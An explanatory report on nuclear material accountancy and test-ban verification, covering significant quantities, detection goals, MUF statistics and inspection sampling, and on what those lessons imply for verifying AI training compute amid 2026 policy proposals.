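# Lessons from nuclear material accountancy and seismic test-ban verification for tracking AI compute

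## What nuclear verification checks, and what checking AI compute would mean

In arms control, verification means checking, by measurement, inspection or remote sensing, that a party is doing what it has promised or declared. States have applied it to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. To safeguard nuclear material and monitor test bans, they had to specify numerically how much cheating inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and how many false accusations they could tolerate. Researchers now ask whether the same approach could apply to compute, the computing work behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

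### Safeguards and the test-ban network

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits states without nuclear weapons never to make them and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how these checks work. A state may hold nuclear material for energy, but it reports the amount and location of all such material on its territory. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, check that buildings match their declared layouts and keep the sites under surveillance. They are looking for diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use. The agency uses "significant quantities" (8 kg for plutonium) to define how much missing material matters. According to the IAEA, its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities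 and other locations in 2024.

Test bans work differently, because there is no stock to declare. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its monitoring network looks for unannounced ones. Around 300 stations record the waves that a blast sends through rock, water and air, or sample the air for radioactive particles, and analysts use the data to estimate where the blast happened. The smallest blast they can detect varies by location. The treaty would also let inspectors visit a suspicious site, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and eight had not done so when Baker wrote.

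### Declarations, errors and false alarms

A declaration is a party's own statement of what it holds or does. Inspectors can check whether it is correct, meaning that the declared material is there in the declared amount, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. They can sometimes confirm the first before the second, as the IAEA's results for 2024 show. That year, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access beyond declared nuclear sites. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed.

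Completeness is the harder half of verification, and the half that has failed in the past. Baker found that older safeguards, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. A test-ban network checks only for completeness.

Even a correct declaration rarely matches the measurements exactly, because measurements have errors. Suppose a coffee merchant's ledger shows 100 sacks of 60 kg each, and the merchant weighs them all to check for theft. The scale is off by about 1 kg per sack, sometimes high and sometimes low. This random error partly cancels, so the total for 100 sacks will typically be off by about 10 kg. Now suppose the scale also reads every sack 1 kg light. This systematic error doesn't cancel, so the measured total comes out about 100 kg short.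 Weighing the sacks again on the same scale won't fix this, so the merchant has to recalibrate it or borrow another.

Suppose the merchant has done that, so that only the random error remains, and calls the police whenever the total is more than 20 kg short. If the errors follow a bell curve, the merchant will call them about 2% of the time when nothing is missing, which is the false alarm probability. If someone has taken 20 kg, the merchant will notice only half the time, which is the detection probability for a theft of that size. Lowering the limit to 10 kg raises the detection probability to about 84%, but it also raises the false alarm probability to about 16%. No choice of limit improves both figures, but a more precise scale can. With half the random error and a 10 kg limit, the merchant detects the theft about 98% of the time and still raises a false alarm only about 2% of the time.

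False alarms add up when a check is repeated. A merchant who applied the 20 kg rule every week would wrongly call the police about once a year. Between states, a false alarm is an accusation of treaty-breaking and a missed violation may mean a bomb, so negotiators have argued over the acceptable rate of each. Seismologists face the same trade-off when they decide how weak a signal to investigate, since their instruments also pick up earthquakes and mine blasts.

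### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model of the kind now in wide use consists of a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust step by step while processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data. The computation that produces or improves a model is called a training run. Developers run it on AI chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. They link thousands of these chips together in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply, cooling and fast cabling that the chips need.

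The size of a run is commonly measured in operations or chip-hours. Operations are individual arithmetic steps, often written FLOP, and some laws attach duties to runs above a threshold such as 10^26 operations. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Converting between the two units requires the chip's rated speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their rated speed and the dates, but not the share achieved, can therefore calculate only an upper limit on the operations.

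One reason to check compute rather than finished models, which are what people worry about, is that nobody can yet check the models well. In its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged current techniques for understanding models' inner workings inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. Compute, by contrast, is physical. The board argues that frontier training requires it, that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, that suppliers can withhold chips but nobody can withhold a copied file, and that inspectors can count compute. The supply chain is also narrow, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

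Baker also notes that the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, and because the materials are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips are scarce and hard to make too, but they emit nothing distinctive, so an inspector has to rely on how bulky they are in large numbers, their electricity use and sales records.

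An AI company's declaration might state how many chips it holds, where they are, and how it divided their hours among training, serving customers and other work (a compute allocation disclosure). The declaration would be correct if the chips were there and did what the company reported, and complete if it left out no chips or large runs. The board sketches one such arrangement, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

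Inspectors can keep looking for plutonium they overlooked, but they can't go back and measure a chip-hour after it has been used. They must measure it as it happens or depend on records, so part of the problem is whether anyone could have altered the records.

### Who is asking for such checks, and what exists

For some years this was mainly a research topic, but in 2026 AI companies took it up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the change to 4 June, when Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that companies and countries are under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government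 to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter was first reported to have 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

The letter asks for the ability to slow down, but its signatories did not ask anyone to do so yet. The link to verification comes from the reasoning around the letter, which does not contain the word. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is real and bind every competitor at once. Some of the experts Nolan cites see nuclear arms control as the model. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate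 a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify.

Governments have so far produced much less. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board-level compliance review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments involves counting chips or training compute.

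Three bills in the US Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant to tracking compute because it would let a federal agency set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is the obvious input to limit, and a regulator would need a way to measure it. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

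The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no AI treaty, but at a September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That same month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a team of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), described how the two countries might turn shared safety goals into claims that each could check, while cautioning that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

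### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear record

Baker's report is the fullest attempt to apply the nuclear experience to AI. It considers only the training of models on industrial quantities of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built onto the chips themselves. For each objection that verification would probably meet, Baker looks for a nuclear case in which states accepted something as bad or worse. Companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already pay for nuclear safeguards. Verifying AI training lacks a precedent, but every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, as when safeguards expanded from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a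 state.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would become manageable if developers first produced secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and if states set up a limited system early and extended it later. The first condition matters most, and experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to meet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for chip-based verification between states that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

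Baker's track record for the nuclear systems shows no known major failure in the strongest version of each, but it also needs careful reading. Those versions have each faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record omits any violation that nobody discovered.

A different kind of evidence comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of arms control agreements. Working from 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published three findings in 2026:

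- Who inspects depends on how many states have joined. In bilateral treaties the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, as when thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for bilateral ones.
- Protection for a state's own surveillance, such as satellites and seismic arrays, appears only in bilateral treaties. All 10 clauses against interfering with it are bilateral, and so are all 7 bans on concealment.
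- Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and the 337 facilities of the test-ban network, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

These figures record what negotiators wrote into treaties. They do not measure which arrangements caught cheats, and some counts are small enough that a handful of US-Soviet agreements could account for them. Still, they make it plausible that a treaty with many members would need a standing inspectorate and rely on continuous monitoring.

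The same paper lists the main weaknesses of the comparison. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the 1997 chemical weapons protocols still largely apply. Senior AI engineers may earn several times an inspector's salary. Chips also have both harmless and dangerous uses, while the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This last contrast is weaker for nuclear verification, because IAEA inspectors have always dealt with materials that have a legitimate use in power stations.

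Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would monitor electricity data, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual compute readings would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have tended not to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron. They leave the calibration of those triggers to later work, so someone still has to decide how much unexplained compute should set off an inspection and how many compliant data centres may be wrongly flagged. Neither they nor the UN board suggests a figure.

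## How much missing material matters, and how soon it must be noticed

Proposals for inspecting AI compute call for catching cheating but give no figure for how much must be caught or how quickly. Nuclear safeguards once had the same gap. In 1970 and 1971 a committee of the IAEA's member states wrote the model for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Its paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". The committee put no number on "timely", "significant" or "early".

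### Where the numbers came from

*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) traces the wording of the safeguards objective to a compromise. An earlier draft tied the objective to material unaccounted for, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured amounts. The negotiators chose the broader idea of detecting diversion because cameras and seals can also reveal a removal. They also included diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove it went into a bomb. A speaker in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript said the drafters left phrases in the objective open, without figures, because so many nations were involved.

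In 1975 the IAEA's Director General gave the problem to a new body, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). Governments nominated its first ten experts, but they served as individuals. *SAGSI*, by Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, lists interpreting paragraph 28 among its first tasks. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the members decided they needed numbers for four things: the amount of material, the time allowed for noticing its loss, the probability of noticing, and the probability of a false alarm. They sent the IAEA their estimates in 1977.

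SAGSI described these figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements, and later published them in its glossary. The group's reports remain confidential, even from the IAEA's own Board, so outsiders know the figures and the main assumptions but have to infer much of the reasoning.

### The significant quantity

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The main values are:

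- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium

Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for both reactors and weapons, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once the share reaches 20%. It classes highly enriched uranium and plutonium as "direct use" material because a state could use them in a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium is "indirect use" material. Its threshold is three times higher because a state would have to enrich it further, and enrichment always leaves some of the uranium-235 behind.

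The values allow for the material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing. The IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The values are also round numbers. For example, the IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent to the 75 kg, though 10 tonnes contains about 71 kg of uranium-235.

A threshold of this kind limits what inspectors can honestly report. In its first annual account, for 1976, the IAEA concluded that none of the 41 states inspected had diverted a significant quantity, then added that the secretariat was confident "there was no diversion at all". Checks designed to find the loss of a whole significant quantity could not support that second statement. In the more careful statement for 1980, which Bytchkov and Carlson also reproduce, the secretariat reported that it had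 detected no anomaly that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount, and considered it reasonable to conclude that the material had stayed in peaceful use.

### From conversion time to detection goal

To decide how soon inspectors should notice a loss, SAGSI and the IAEA started from how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA calls this the conversion time, and it sets the detection goals roughly to match:

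| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | Days or weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

Inspectors have longer to detect missing irradiated fuel (fuel that has been in a reactor) because a state would first have to separate the plutonium or uranium from intensely radioactive waste.

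The IAEA's estimates assume that all the necessary plants already exist, if need be in secret, that the state has rehearsed the process, and that the rest of the weapon is ready. They leave out only the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for its Board, explains that the goals date from a system in which inspectors could not rule out that a state had this capability. The IAEA therefore treated every state as if it did. This made the rules the same for all states, but very cautious for a state with one research reactor and no weapons programme.

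### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A state could remove a significant quantity all at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in small amounts that add up to one over an accounting period of about a year, which it calls protracted diversion. Similarly, a coffee merchant who lost a truckload overnight would notice at the next look around the warehouse, but one who lost a few handfuls every day would find out only by weighing the whole stock and comparing it with the ledger.

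The IAEA's inspection goal for each plant accordingly has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For the quantity component, inspectors must do enough work over the accounting period to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity and that the plant has not secretly produced or separated direct-use material. They rely mainly on the full annual stocktaking, which could come almost a year after an abrupt diversion. The timeliness component therefore requires interim checks at intervals matched to the detection goals, monthly for separated plutonium and quarterly for spent fuel. According to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, the IAEA gives more weight to the quantity component when it draws its overall conclusions.

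The Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA's detailed inspection rules, use three grades of detection probability: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). The IAEA assigns the higher grades to checks on direct-use material. How soon inspectors notice a loss depends on this probability as well as on how often they check. If each monthly check independently has a 50% chance of revealing a particular loss, there is a 25% chance that the loss will still be undiscovered after two months.

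The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, points out that however small a diversion the IAEA sets out to detect in a given period, a state can try to take the same amount over a longer period. The office still saw value in the threshold, since a state that has to divert material slowly gets its weapon later. Paragraph 28 also lists deterrence as a benefit, but the IAEA regards it as essentially impossible to quantify and says only that it should rise with the chance of detection.

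### Longer limits for states with no sign of secret work

For some years the IAEA's staff applied these goals unevenly. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, recounts that a new head of safeguards ordered a single set of rules in 1987 and that, after three years' work, the Safeguards Criteria came into force in 1991. They told inspectors how often to visit each type of plant and how much to check. The IAEA acknowledged in its 2014 paper that the criteria listed activities without the objectives behind them, so staff had come to concentrate on completing the list.

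Uniform rules also sent most inspectors to the countries with the most nuclear plants. Those countries, including European Union members with their own regional inspectors, complained of too many inspections. Carlson objected that places with a high risk of weapons development got too little attention.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA wider access and a way to treat states differently. If the IAEA found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state, it could draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999, and in 2001 it began adjusting inspections in states that had received this conclusion. By August 2014 there were 53 such states.

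According to Larrimore, the IAEA changed its timeliness goals only once in 40 years, when it lengthened the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year. The three-month goal was based on the possibility that a state might have a secret plant ready to extract the plutonium. If inspectors would probably notice preparations for such a plant and have seen none, the state probably lacks one and would need much longer than three months, so quarterly checks would add little.

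The longer limit depends on a judgement that is harder to test than a count of fuel rods. Carlson, who supported the change, conceded that a finding that something is absent can never be as definitive as a measurement of a declared stock. The IAEA therefore reviews the broader conclusion every year. Larrimore recalls that the agency was also cautious about drawing that conclusion after secret nuclear work came to light in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004.

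Since then, the IAEA has moved further from a fixed timetable. In the edition of the glossary that Cochran quoted in 2005, detection time was the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In the 2022 edition, it is an estimate of the time available to detect one step on a state's possible route to weapon material. Inspection planners now set targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. They can also use remote monitoring and random inspections to meet a time limit without a fixed schedule of visits. At the end of 2013, the IAEA was receiving data remotely from 278 surveillance and radiation systems in 123 facilities, and it had short-notice random inspections in place at 46 facilities. Random inspections mean that a state planning a diversion can't count on even a week before inspectors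 arrive, though they don't guarantee discovery within a month.

### Are the goals strict enough?

Cochran, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that they are not, on both quantity and time.

The NRDC considered the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium too high by a factor of about eight. If so, a plant could lose enough material for several weapons while inspectors correctly reported that no significant quantity was missing. The error would also affect the time limits, because a state that needs less material might process it faster.

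The IAEA's definitions and Board papers suggest why it has kept the values. It uses them to plan inspections, not to describe the smallest possible weapon, and they include an allowance for losses. Tightening them would also require more inspection and more money. Safeguards agreements oblige the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to do the job, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that member states had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985. Measurement errors at the largest plants already cast doubt on whether inspectors can detect the loss of even 8 kg of plutonium in a year.

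These are good reasons for not promising more than inspectors can deliver, but they do not show that the values are right, and the IAEA's wording invites criticism. It defines a significant quantity as an amount for which a weapon "cannot be excluded", which sounds like a minimum below which nobody need worry. Bytchkov and Carlson explain the term as the amount required to make one device, which could be well above the minimum a skilled weapon maker needs. Cochran's criticism is strong against the first reading but much weaker against the second.

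Cochran accepted the IAEA's estimate that a prepared state could convert plutonium metal into weapon parts within days, and found it puzzling that the agency's goal for detecting the loss of that material was a month. If inspectors visit on the first of each month and a state removes plutonium on the second, the parts could be finished before the next visit. More frequent visits would not solve the problem. Even if inspectors noticed the loss at once, Cochran argued, a few days would be too short for IAEA staff to write a report and for the Board to take it to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work.

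How serious this is depends on what detection is for. Larrimore thinks inspectors should give the Board "early warning", so that governments have time to act before a state has a weapon. By that standard, no practicable schedule of visits is adequate for separated plutonium if the state holding it is fully prepared. If the purpose is deterrence, discovery after a month is still useful, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to start. The IAEA assumes complete readiness, and a state that still had to build or test something would give inspectors more time. But Cochran doubted that the IAEA could rely on seeing such preparations, citing Iran and North Korea as evidence that a state can hide a small enrichment plant. That doubt also applies to the longer limits for states with the broader conclusion.

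Cochran wanted detection goals at the short end of the conversion times, but his main remedy was to keep the material away from states without nuclear weapons. They would hold no significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, would run no enrichment plants, and would do no reprocessing, even on a small scale. This would deal with short conversion times better than any inspection schedule. It would also require those states to give up activities that many regard as part of the treaty's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Japan, Germany and the Netherlands had already built such plants under safeguards.

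## The material balance and its statistical test

Whether inspectors can notice the loss of 8 kg of plutonium depends partly on its form. At most reactors, nuclear material stays inside fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count the assemblies and check that nobody has altered them. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, has no such items to count. Material enters in one chemical form, passes through tanks and pipes, and leaves in another, so the operator has to measure it. Every measurement is slightly wrong, so the books never quite balance, even when no material is missing. The IAEA calls such plants bulk handling facilities and uses a statistical test to judge whether an imbalance is larger than measurement error would explain.

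### Drawing up the balance

The operator starts by dividing the plant into material balance areas. Under the model safeguards agreement, an area qualifies if the operator can determine how much material crosses its boundary in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and out without inspecting the step itself.

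An accounting period runs from one full stocktaking to the next, usually a year. During the period the operator records every batch that enters or leaves the area. At the end, staff clean out the equipment as far as they can and measure what they have. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that ought to be there. Suppose a plant begins the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,950 kg. Its book inventory is 350 kg. If the stocktaking total is 346 kg, MUF is 4 kg, and if it is 353 kg, MUF is −3 kg, an apparent gain. Where an area holds only countable items, the IAEA expects MUF to be exactly zero and investigates any other result as a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. In a bulk area, it expects a nonzero MUF.

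Part of the 4 kg may still be in the building. Powder and solution stick to the inside of equipment, and some of this "hold-up" comes out only when the owner dismantles the plant. Operators estimate hold-up with models of each piece of equipment, which is less accurate than weighing and sampling. Plutonium also leaves in waste, such as the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments measure it poorly.

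Another discrepancy can arise before the material enters the process. If one plant ships a drum as 100 kg and the next plant measures 95 kg, the IAEA records a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg and tests it separately. Reprocessing plants are prone to such differences because they receive spent fuel with only an estimate of its plutonium content.

A small MUF does not prove that no material has been diverted, because an operator who could enter waste, discards and similar losses unchecked could bring MUF to any value. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" and looks for unusual trends in them.

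### How measurement errors combine

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that MUF would have if measurement error were its only cause. To calculate it, analysts estimate the error in each of the four terms of the balance and combine them. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)

If the errors in the invented plant above are 1 kg for each inventory, 8 kg for the additions and 6 kg for the removals, their squares add up to 102. Sigma-MUF is therefore about 10 kg, and a MUF of 4 kg is unremarkable. Sigma-MUF is less than the 16 kg that simple addition would give, because errors in different terms sometimes offset each other.

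The 8 kg and 6 kg themselves come from hundreds of smaller measurements, and here the distinction between random and systematic error, which the coffee merchant met with a faulty scale, decides the result. If someone measures the same item n times, the standard deviation of the average is:

√(σ²(random)/n + σ²(systematic))

Only the random error shrinks as n grows. With a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5%, a single measurement has an uncertainty of about 1.1%. Averaging four measurements reduces this to 0.7% and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.51%, but no number of repeats will bring it below 0.5%. The same is true of a year's output measured batch by batch, since a calibration error shifts every batch, and therefore the total, by the same percentage.

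Material accounting is harder at larger plants. When a plant's throughput grows tenfold, the error from an uncorrected bias also grows tenfold, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same.

Laboratories limit systematic error by measuring standards of known content and correcting for the bias they find, although some unknown bias always remains. Recalibration also helps, because each calibration has a different error and these errors can partly cancel over several periods. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives a variance formula for a simplified plant in which the systematic error from the inventories depends on the difference between the opening and closing amounts. A detector that reads 1% high at both stocktakings therefore adds little error to the balance if the two amounts are similar. Errors in measuring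 what enters and what leaves do not cancel in this way, because each stream has its own systematic error.

### What accuracy the IAEA expects

In the 1970s the IAEA set down the uncertainty it expected a plant of each type to achieve when closing a balance. The IAEA still publishes these values, as standard deviations relative to the amount of material:

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
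| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Accuracy is worst for scrap and waste because their contents are mixed and uneven, so that no small sample represents the whole drum.

These figures describe whole plants. The IAEA judges individual measurements, such as a laboratory's analysis of the plutonium in a solution, against International Target Values. Each gives the random and systematic uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve in a single measurement of a given material by a given method under normal working conditions. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), they are neither regulatory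 requirements nor the best results that an ideal laboratory could obtain.

European safeguards laboratories drew up the first list in 1979, for chemical analysis only. The IAEA issued its own in 1993 and added portable radiation detectors, which inspectors use to measure material without taking a sample. It has revised the values several times since. Its analysts start from a database of more than 30 years of paired results, in which the operator and an inspector measured the same material. They split the disagreements into random and systematic parts, and outside experts review the estimates. Because the values come from real disagreements, they include errors from sources that nobody has identified. A calculation that adds up only the known sources would understate the error.

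### The smallest loss the test can find

The test assumes at first that nothing is missing. MUF should then follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation sigma-MUF. An analyst chooses a limit and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it. For a false alarm probability of 5%, the limit is 1.645 sigma-MUF, since 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre.

If someone has removed an amount L, the curve keeps its shape but its centre moves to L. A loss equal to the limit would trigger the alarm only half the time. For the alarm to sound 95% of the time, L must be 1.645 standard deviations above the limit. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is therefore 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 sigma-MUF. Shoman and Honnold (2022) derive the same relation in *The Power of Priors*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Burr and colleagues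 add that a plant that also tests for apparent gains needs a higher limit, 1.96 sigma-MUF, and can then reliably detect only losses above about 3.6 sigma-MUF.

The IAEA once used this reasoning to state what accounting could achieve. It multiplied 3.29 by the expected uncertainty for the type of plant and by the amount of material passing through the plant between stocktakings, and called the result the expected accountancy capability.

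The best-known application is to the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that with an uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports the result.

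That figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and a sigma-MUF of about 75 kg. The alarm limit would be about 123 kg. If 8 kg went missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing was missing. For the annual balance to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, sigma-MUF would have to be no more than 2.4 kg, or about 0.03% of throughput, which is about a thirtieth of the value the IAEA expects.

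The 246 kg is the size of loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, mistakenly describes it as the amount a diversion must exceed before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. A loss of half that amount could set off the alarm, and the alarm would show only that measurement error was an unlikely explanation. The cause could be plutonium stuck in the pipes, a clerical error or a diversion, and someone would have to find out which.

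### Choosing the false alarm rate

The 5% false-alarm rate dates from the advisory group that set the detection goals in the 1970s. The IAEA now gives 1% as a typical value, explaining that a small rate limits the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate. At Rokkasho, the 1% rate would raise the alarm limit from 123 kg to about 174 kg and lower the chance of detecting a 246 kg loss from 95% to about 83%. The smallest loss detectable with 95% probability would rise to nearly 300 kg.

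Lyman, by contrast, wanted the IAEA to tolerate more false alarms. He argued that people had accepted more of them at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the sake of security, and that plutonium deserved at least the same caution. The principle is reasonable, but applying it would help little at the largest plants. At Rokkasho, where sigma-MUF is 75 kg, a false alarm rate of 20% would still give only about a 23% chance of an alarm after an 8 kg loss. Almost all the difficulty there comes from measurement uncertainty, though the choice of rate matters a great deal at a plant where sigma-MUF is 2 or 3 kg.

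### Checking the operator's figures

So far every number in the balance has come from the operator. In a country's own accounting system, which guards against theft by insiders, the authorities can assume that the plant's records are honest. International inspectors cannot assume this, because the state and the operator may be working together.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of concealing a diversion. In "diversion into MUF", the records reflect the removal, and the diverter hopes that the loss will pass as measurement error. The statistical test is designed to detect this. In "diversion into D", the operator leaves the records unchanged, so they overstate the contents of some containers. MUF then looks normal, and inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the containers themselves.

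Inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of items and subtract their own value from the operator's to get an operator–inspector difference for each one. They then multiply the average difference for a group of similar items by the number of items in the group. This gives the D statistic, an estimate of the total discrepancy, which the IAEA tests against its own standard deviation in the same way as MUF. Analysts can also recalculate the balance with the inspectors' figures in place of the operator's. If inspectors have measured most of the important groups of items, this "inspector's MUF" can reveal a loss hidden by either method or split between them.

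Inspectors cannot remeasure everything, so they need a rule for how many items to choose. The IAEA uses:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the group, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D (unrelated to the D statistic) is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. If inspectors pick n of the N items at random, they have a chance of about 1 − n/N of missing a particular emptied item and about (1 − n/N)^D of missing all D. Setting the latter equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

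If a store has 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg, a diverter would have to empty at least four containers, so D is 4. Inspectors need to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of choosing at least one of those four, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. The IAEA's high grade of detection therefore takes almost three times as many checks as its medium grade. The rule would suit any large set of countable items, including AI chips.

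The formula assumes that an inspector who measures an emptied container will recognise it as empty. That is a safe assumption when all the material is gone, which the IAEA calls a gross defect. But a diverter might take half the contents of more containers (a partial defect) or a small fraction from very many (a bias defect). When more containers are affected, inspectors can use a smaller sample to find one, but each measurement must be more accurate. Inspectors commonly check most items with quick instruments and send a few samples to a laboratory. The detection probability is the chance of selecting an altered item multiplied by the chance of recognising it, so a check at the 90% level can achieve less than 90% detection.

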